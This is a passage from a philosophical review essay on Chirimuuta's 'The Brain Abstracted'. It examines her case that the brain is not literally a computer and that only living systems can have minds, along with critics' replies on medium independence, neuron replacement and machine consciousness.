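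Chirimuuta uses weather simulation to illustrate the limits of models that leave out material structure. A simulation can predict a storm accurately by reproducing how pressure, temperature and humidity affect one another, but we call it only a simulation because it contains no wind or rain. If the brain literally computed, it would be unlike any other natural object, because a model that captured a few of its functional relationships would reproduce what it does, not merely simulate it. She finds this implausible.

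The weather example does not settle the matter, because some simulations do what the original does. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator on a phone gives real sums. The brain is more like the calculator if its functions consist in processing information rather than in something more physical, which is what the two sides disagree about. The protein example gives Chirimuuta a better argument, since neurons signal to one another using proteins whose shapes determine which molecules they bind. This shows that the brain's material matters to how it works, but she needs a further argument to show that no other material could do the same job.

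### What the limit concedes

Chirimuuta adds in the same comment that the brain may be much closer to an analogue computer, in which structure and function are more connected. Analogue computers represent quantities as physical magnitudes rather than strings of digits. For example, the differential analyser is a mechanical computer that solves differential equations. The rotation and displacement of its parts represent the variables, and the machine calculates through their movement.

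Burnston complains that the book ignores analogue computation because Chirimuuta takes computation to consist of separate algorithmic stages. Neuroscientists are now willing to say that the changing activity of a population of neurons performs a computation, even if nobody can divide it into such stages. Philosophers have developed accounts of analogue computation that cover these explanations.

Limiting the argument to digital computers concedes a good deal. Chirimuuta remarks in the book that neuroscientists who deny that the brain is a computer usually mean only that it isn't a digital, serial machine, and still regard it as a computer of some other kind. They could accept everything she says about digital computers and still believe that the brain literally computes. Her argument counts against the view that the brain's software could be separated from its hardware, but not against the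 view that the brain computes.

It is also hard to reconcile with the book's unqualified statement that the real brain could not be a computer. Burnston points out that this is a claim about what the brain is, and by Chirimuuta's own standards she could make such a claim only from within another simplifying framework. It would be more consistent to say only that we should not identify the brain with a computer, without adding that some other description is closer to the truth.

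Burnston makes a parallel complaint that Chirimuuta ties mechanism to discrete, unchanging parts. Burnston suggests that mechanism has long combined a belief in basic parts with a method of taking systems apart, and that researchers can keep the method while giving up the belief. That would explain why neuroscientists who study networks and the effects of context still describe much of their work as a search for mechanisms. If Burnston is right, Chirimuuta's criticisms of computation and mechanism apply mainly to versions that many of their defenders have already abandoned.

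### Computing without implementing the model

Danielle Williams, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, uses mechanism to defend the claim that part of cognition is computation. Haueis reports that Williams, in the journal symposium, tries to avoid two difficulties that Chirimuuta raises for the literal interpretation. Its supporters need an account of implementation on which a brick wall does not compute. They must also hold that different materials can carry out the same computation, and philosophers dispute the evidence for this. Williams replies that on mechanistic or analogical accounts, cognitive systems compute even if the brain does not literally implement the descriptions in neuroscientists' models. One may also accept that different materials can realize a computation and still deny that artificial intelligence computes and realizes cognition in a strong sense.

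*Two senses of medium independence* by Williams explains that the mechanistic account starts from a physical system instead of a formal description. The system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule, and if only some of the physical properties of those states matter to the rule. Researchers describe the system by leaving out the other properties. They do not have to show that it realizes an abstract mathematical object such as a Turing machine. A brick wall doesn't compute, even if we can match its states to a program, because computing is not its function.

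The literal interpretation conflates the claim that Marr's cells compute something with the claim that they compute the Laplacian of Gaussian. This defence separates them, so the first may be true even if the second is false. The difference between the cells' responses to light and dark edges would then show that Marr's model is only approximate, but would have no bearing on whether the cells compute. Chirimuuta could remain cautious about particular models without denying that brains compute. But mechanists must explain which biological functions are functions of computing, and this is no easier than deciding which of Matthen's interpretations are right.

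### Medium independence

The mechanistic account is largely the work of the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who developed it further with the engineer Neal Anderson in *The Physical Signature of Computation*. The Brains Blog held a symposium on their book in autumn 2024, where Chirimuuta (2024) argued in *The Case Against Medium Independence* that signalling in the brain depends on its medium because medium independence would waste energy. A digital computer uses two ranges of voltage for 0 and 1, and stopping its other physical properties from interfering requires resources such as cooling fans.

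She compares this with using sheep on a hillside to send messages. We could put up electric fences to keep the sheep on fixed paths, in which case any other movable objects would work equally well. Or we could let the sheep roam and slowly work out a code that exploits their responses to terrain, weather and hunger. The free sheep would convey more information with fewer resources, but we could not replace them with goats without changing the code. Brains had to save energy as they evolved, so Chirimuuta expects them to work more like the free sheep.

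Anderson and Piccinini's reply defended their own book and did not comment on *The Brain Abstracted*. They argued that medium independence holds for all computation, digital or not. Morse code, for example, can travel through any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses. The medium affects the speed and cost of a transmission, but the message is the same. In their view, Chirimuuta had shown only that the way neural tissue implements its computations depends on the tissue, just as every implementation depends on its medium. They agreed with her that the brain is not a digital computer.

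They also gave reasons for thinking that the brain computes. Spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, matter because of their frequency and timing, and other materials could produce the same pattern. The nervous system also encodes physically different things, such as light and sound, in physically similar signals, which suggests that the pattern matters more than what carries it.

This is a good reply if medium independence means only that another material could in principle carry out the same computation, since efficiency cannot then show that the brain's computations are tied to its tissue. In her 2026 paper *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta responds by asking what is possible in practice. She grants that formal systems are medium independent by definition, but doubts that the brain implements one. People invented digital computers to implement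 formal systems, whereas evolution "did not have formal systems in mind". She gives the same answer to Drayson, who had argued that computation in neural tissue, as the implementation of a formal system, is just as medium independent as computation in electronics. Neuroscientists who make an abstract model by leaving out details have not thereby found a mathematical object in the brain.

Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions. Some formal description must account for everything researchers have found the system can do, and people must be able to implement that description in a fundamentally different material with resources they could reasonably expect to have. Current artificial neural networks are feasible to build but omit too much, including all the brain's chemical signalling. A description that also covered the molecules might be complete,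 but she thinks running it would take far more resources than people could expect to have. She concludes that the brain is probably practically medium dependent.

The argument about saving energy also applies if we replace the sheep with a human forearm. If we use only two positions of the arm as signals, each signal carries one bit of information. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, each signal carries three bits, but mistakes become more likely because neighbouring angles look alike. It can therefore be worth using more energy for accuracy, as the brain sometimes does. Chirimuuta reports that most of the brain's signalling relies on local chemistry, which uses little energy, while spikes use more and carry signals that need precise timing over long distances. Spikes are fairly uniform pulses, so to some extent evolution did build something like the fences in the sheep example. She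 allows that dependence on the medium comes in degrees, and the degree may well vary between kinds of signal.

The new test also changes what she conceded about analogue computers. She now counts most of them as practically medium independent, since a mechanical integrator would work the same with a rigid plastic disc as with a metal one. If the brain fails the test, it differs from these machines as well as from digital ones. But failing the test would not show that the brain isn't a computer. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to fail it too, because no classical machine could match their speed, and they would still compute. Her efficiency argument is therefore about how hard the brain would be to copy, and she says explicitly that it applies whether or not the brain computes.

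## Could a machine that is not alive have a mind?

Chirimuuta denies that the brain is a computer, and she also denies that a computer could have a mind without working like a brain, in the way that an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In the ninth chapter, she defends biologism, the claim that only living systems have minds, and concentrates on sentience and understanding. Sentience is the capacity for conscious experience, such as the experience of seeing a friend's face. She describes understanding as the activity of making sense of the world, by beings who constantly act in it. She calls her position biological naturalism, a term she takes from the philosopher John Searle, but she does not adopt his view that the brain by itself causes the mind.

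Chirimuuta thinks people find conscious computers plausible largely because they commit the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, mistaking an abstraction for the concrete thing it came from. The phrase comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who complained in 1925 that modern philosophy had ruined itself by accepting the abstractions of science as the most concrete account of the facts. She thinks the mistake does little harm in the laboratory, because treating the brain as if it were a simplified model saves neuroscientists effort, and a colleague with a different kind of model will probably notice what they have missed. It is much more serious for philosophers, who want to know what consciousness is and may be looking for it in a model that leaves it out.

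### An explanation without experience

Chirimuuta's example is core object recognition, the ability of people and other primates to recognise an object within about a tenth of a second, without needing to attend to it. Some artificial neural networks do this as well as people, and they predict activity in parts of the visual cortex that researchers had found hard to model. But a person who recognises a cup also sees it, and she assumes, as most people do, that the network sees nothing.

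On the literal interpretation, the network and the brain recognise objects by performing the same kind of computation, so it is puzzling that only the brain's computation comes with experience. The analogical interpretation removes this puzzle because scientists built the explanation of object recognition out of features that brains share with computers, so it could never have included consciousness.

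Figdor objects that nobody expects these networks to explain experience, so it is no failing that they don't. Chirimuuta agrees about the current models of vision, but replies that enthusiasts for deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) expect the technology to develop into a conscious general intelligence, which scientists could take apart to learn how consciousness works. That may be a fair description of their hopes, but a gap in our explanations is not evidence about which things are conscious. Chirimuuta recognises this in the book and offers a further argument about machines themselves.

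### From missing structure to impossibility

Chirimuuta states this argument most concisely in the comments below Figdor's post. Every model leaves out details of its target, and computational models of the brain leave out most of its structure. In living things, function depends on structure. A digital computer can reproduce very little of the brain's structure, so no model running on one could have the general intelligence with sentience that we have so far observed only in animals. She claims that the laws of nature rule this out, not that it is logically impossible. That is enough for her purposes, because people who hope to live forever as software need it to be possible under the actual laws of nature.

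The scope of the claim is less clear. In the book, Chirimuuta applies it to all machines except hypothetical ones that synthetic biologists might build from living material. In the exchange with Figdor, she first repeats it for non-living machines in general, but then explains that the chapter's claim concerns models on standard digital computers. She calls it an open question how far engineers could get with neuromorphic hardware, which is designed to work more like nervous tissue, and adds, "My bet is, not all the way." Biologism depends on this bet as well as on the firmer claim about digital computers, because a sentient neuromorphic machine would have a mind without being alive.

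To complete the argument even for digital computers, Chirimuuta has to show that sentience and understanding depend on structure that a digital computer can't reproduce. A function can depend on structure and still have an artificial substitute. A heart valve works because of its structure, but surgeons can replace it with one made of carbon and metal, since only some of that structure matters to the flow of blood.

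### Replacing neurons one at a time

The book comes closest to showing this when it discusses a thought experiment. The philosopher Susan Schneider, building on an argument by David Chalmers, imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. It seems implausible that the person's consciousness would fade or suddenly switch off along the way, so the finished silicon brain should be conscious too. Schneider does not endorse this conclusion about machines, and prefers to wait and see which kinds, if any, turn out to be conscious.

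Chirimuuta questions whether a silicon part could ever do everything a neuron does. She thinks the idea seems plausible because we are used to simple models that summarise a neuron by the stimuli it responds to, as if nothing else about the cell mattered to cognition. A real neuron is also sensitive to small changes in its chemistry. She recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which the only sufficiently exact map of an empire is as large as the empire. She suggests that a perfect substitute for a neuron would likewise be more a duplicate than a model.

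This is a good objection to a thought experiment that assumes the hardest part. But the substitute would only have to be as exact as consciousness requires, and nobody knows how exact that is. Chirimuuta mentions evidence that neurons keep performing the same way while the composition of their membranes changes, so they must tolerate some variation. She still thinks an adequate substitute would have to be far more like living tissue than any electronic component is. She may be right, but we would need to know much more about consciousness to check her estimate of how much detail matters.

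### Which features matter?

Figdor presses this point by asking which of the biological features that models omit matter for consciousness and understanding, and why. Figdor calls this the key question for any neuroscientist, and is disappointed that Chirimuuta, who trained as one, explains the importance of biology no better than Searle did. Saying that minds must depend on whatever computers lack merely assumes that the missing features are necessary. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, has a similar complaint about biological naturalists in general, who often leave it unclear which property computers lack or why it matters.

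Chirimuuta answers with the story of someone who searches for lost keys only under the streetlight. She compares computation to the streetlight because it gives researchers the best light they have yet had on how ordinary matter can do anything like thinking. But computers perform great feats of intelligence "without a glimmer of sentience", so she thinks the keys to consciousness are probably in the dark. She admits that her training in visual neuroscience did not prepare her to say where to start looking.

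The story gives us a good reason to search more widely. But if we don't know what the keys are, we can't be sure that no computer could have them. Not everyone agrees that computers lack sentience, either. Chirimuuta opens the chapter with a 2020 remark by Chalmers, who was open to the idea that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious, and so was also open to the idea that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, is conscious.

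Figdor also asks why a more elaborate model could not include whatever matters. Current networks treat neurons as the cells that process information and leave out glia, on the assumption that glia only keep the neurons supplied. If glia turn out to contribute to cognition, modellers could add parameters for them. Chirimuuta doubts this, because the brain relies on elaborate communication at many levels and she sees no reason to think that standard electronic components could duplicate it and work seamlessly with living neurons in real time. She adds that some engineers who recognise this difficulty have turned to neuromorphic designs, which may not succeed either.

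A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly and in real time. Many deaf people who have one can follow speech, although what they hear is much coarser than normal hearing. This fits Chirimuuta's view that electronics can replicate the functions of nervous tissue only roughly, but this limitation is no reason to think that engineers could never make the match closer.

Figdor's tourist map suggests the more modest view that networks capture something about the mind. Figdor compares them with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. The model leaves out much of what neurons do but captures some of it. Chirimuuta's list of what networks omit also includes much of how the brain learns, which involves changes in the strength of synapses and processes both smaller and larger than the cell. These omissions show that current networks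 are poor maps of the brain, which Figdor does not dispute. Figdor writes that only the "very strong claim" of impossibility is at issue, not the brain's complexity or the deficiency of current models.

Figdor is right about this. In her replies, Chirimuuta explains why we have no good reason to expect a digital computer to be sentient, but this doesn't show that one can't be. To argue that it's impossible, she would have to identify something that sentience requires and show that no digital machine could have it. Her evidence fits better with the weaker position of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also believes that consciousness depends on our being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

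### Scaling up

Chirimuuta argues separately against expecting networks to acquire minds once they are big enough. In the nineteenth century, steam locomotives could pull heavier loads than the best shire horse, but it would have been absurd to expect later engines to jump fences. Locomotives were so strong because they did only one of the many things a horse does. She says the same of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and of ChatGPT, which she likens to a person only in its ability to produce sentences. Engineers could try to add consciousness as another ability, but they would not know what to add, because computational explanations assume that consciousness makes no difference to performance.

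Chirimuuta finds evidence of a deeper difference between networks and people in the mistakes networks make. Networks trained on standard collections of photographs tend to classify objects by texture, while people go by shape. A faint pattern laid over a photograph of a beagle can make a network classify the dog as an ostrich with 99 percent confidence, although the picture looks the same to us. We know that a shaved cat is still a cat because we think of cats as things with essential and inessential properties. A network, she argues, has only the statistics of its data and no notion of the things behind them. She believes that understanding comes from acting in the world of one's own accord, which only living systems do.

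By December 2026 AI systems had become far more capable than in 2024, which weakens the part of her claim about general intelligence but is not direct evidence about sentience. The locomotive comparison fits a program that only plays Go much better than it fits a single model that can hold a conversation, write software and do mathematics.

In her 2026 paper on practical medium dependence, Chirimuuta allows that networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. She considers human-like general intelligence unfeasible on digital hardware, but her definition of it includes consciousness and understanding, so greater ability alone could never refute her. She would also resist separating consciousness from understanding, since she holds that sentient creatures have a meaningful world around them and that this takes some activity of understanding.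 But if understanding in her sense requires being alive, then saying that machines lack it just restates part of biologism, and she can't also use it as evidence for biologism.

### Too messy or too neat?

Adams and Browning distinguish two arguments for biologism. According to Haueis's summary of their commentary, the "too messy" argument is that minds require biological complexity. Chemical processes inside and around neurons affect how the brain handles information, directs attention and guides action, and these processes are too intertwined for digital systems to emulate. The "too neat" argument is that living brains are vastly more energy-efficient than our best computers. Adams and Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta accepts, and whether the two are compatible.

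Chirimuuta answers Adams and Browning in her *Responses to commentaries*, but her paper on practical medium dependence already suggests how the arguments could fit together, even though a tangle of overlapping processes sounds wasteful and an efficient machine usually has few parts that do nothing useful. The paper gives a later version of the argument from cost that she had illustrated with the free-roaming sheep. It argues that the brain saves energy by using many of its physical properties as signals. For instance, cells reuse the chemical pathways of their metabolism to carry information. On this view, the brain is efficient because of the overlap that looks like a mess to a modeller, and a digital computer has to spend energy simulating details that take the brain almost no extra energy. Chirimuuta cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster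 uses about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much.

So the two arguments are compatible, and together they partly answer Figdor. If evolution selected against wasting the brain's material, we should expect many of the brain's details to matter. But the brain also regulates breathing and body temperature, and a detail may matter to signalling without mattering to consciousness. Efficiency is not obviously relevant to consciousness either. A person whose brain needed twice as much energy would still be conscious, and a very wasteful machine might be conscious too.

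The argument from resource requirements also does not show that a digital mind is impossible. Chirimuuta treats an unfeasible computation as nomologically impossible only when it would need resources on a cosmic scale, such as a planet-sized machine that consumed the sun's entire output for a billion years. She leaves it to future work to estimate whether simulating the brain's chemistry would need that much, or only more energy than we can supply with current technology. In the second case, the obstacle could disappear as technology improves.

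### What can we know about networks and consciousness?

Burnston complains that Chirimuuta simply assumes that deep networks are unintelligible. Their predictions result from a huge number of small adjustments during training, so it is hard to say which aspects of a network produce its outputs. But many researchers are trying to find simpler descriptions of what networks do and relate these to the brain. Burnston thinks that nobody can rule out their success, though it is not guaranteed.

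Chirimuuta is more open about this than Burnston suggests. She discusses a proposal by the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording to study the rules by which a network learns, which are easier to understand than the trained network because programmers write them. She says it remains to be seen whether such projects will succeed, though she doubts the rules will tell us much about brains. Engineers usually train a network before using it, whereas animals learn and act at the same time. A network trained on something new may also lose what it learned before. These differences are a reason to be careful in comparing networks with brains, but they do not make the networks unintelligible.

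Chirimuuta's own argument about the shaved cat depends on understanding neural networks to some extent. Researchers discovered that networks rely on texture by showing them images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. They could then explain some mistakes that had looked random. If Chirimuuta can use this result to argue that networks lack understanding, she has to accept that further results might reveal more similarities to human thought, or fewer.

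Burnston also objects that Chirimuuta abandons her neutrality when she says flatly that computers could not be conscious, just as she does when she denies that the brain is a computer. Burnston thinks she should say only that identifying consciousness with computation is a mistake. In the PhilPeople abstract of their commentary, Adams and Browning attribute to the book a "Kantian humility" about what we can know of the brain, which makes a confident claim about the limits of all machines look even more out of place.

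Chirimuuta could reply that philosophers need not be as neutral as scientists, and she does tell Figdor that philosophy has a role here beyond the limits of empirical science. But her claim is about what the laws of nature allow, and philosophy can't establish that without science. Her evidence for it comes from findings about proteins, membranes and chemical signals, and if formal idealism applies to those findings too, they are a poor basis for saying what is impossible. On Burnston's more cautious version, she could still object that Schneider and Chalmers mistake a model of the neuron for the neuron itself, but she could not conclude that only living things have minds.
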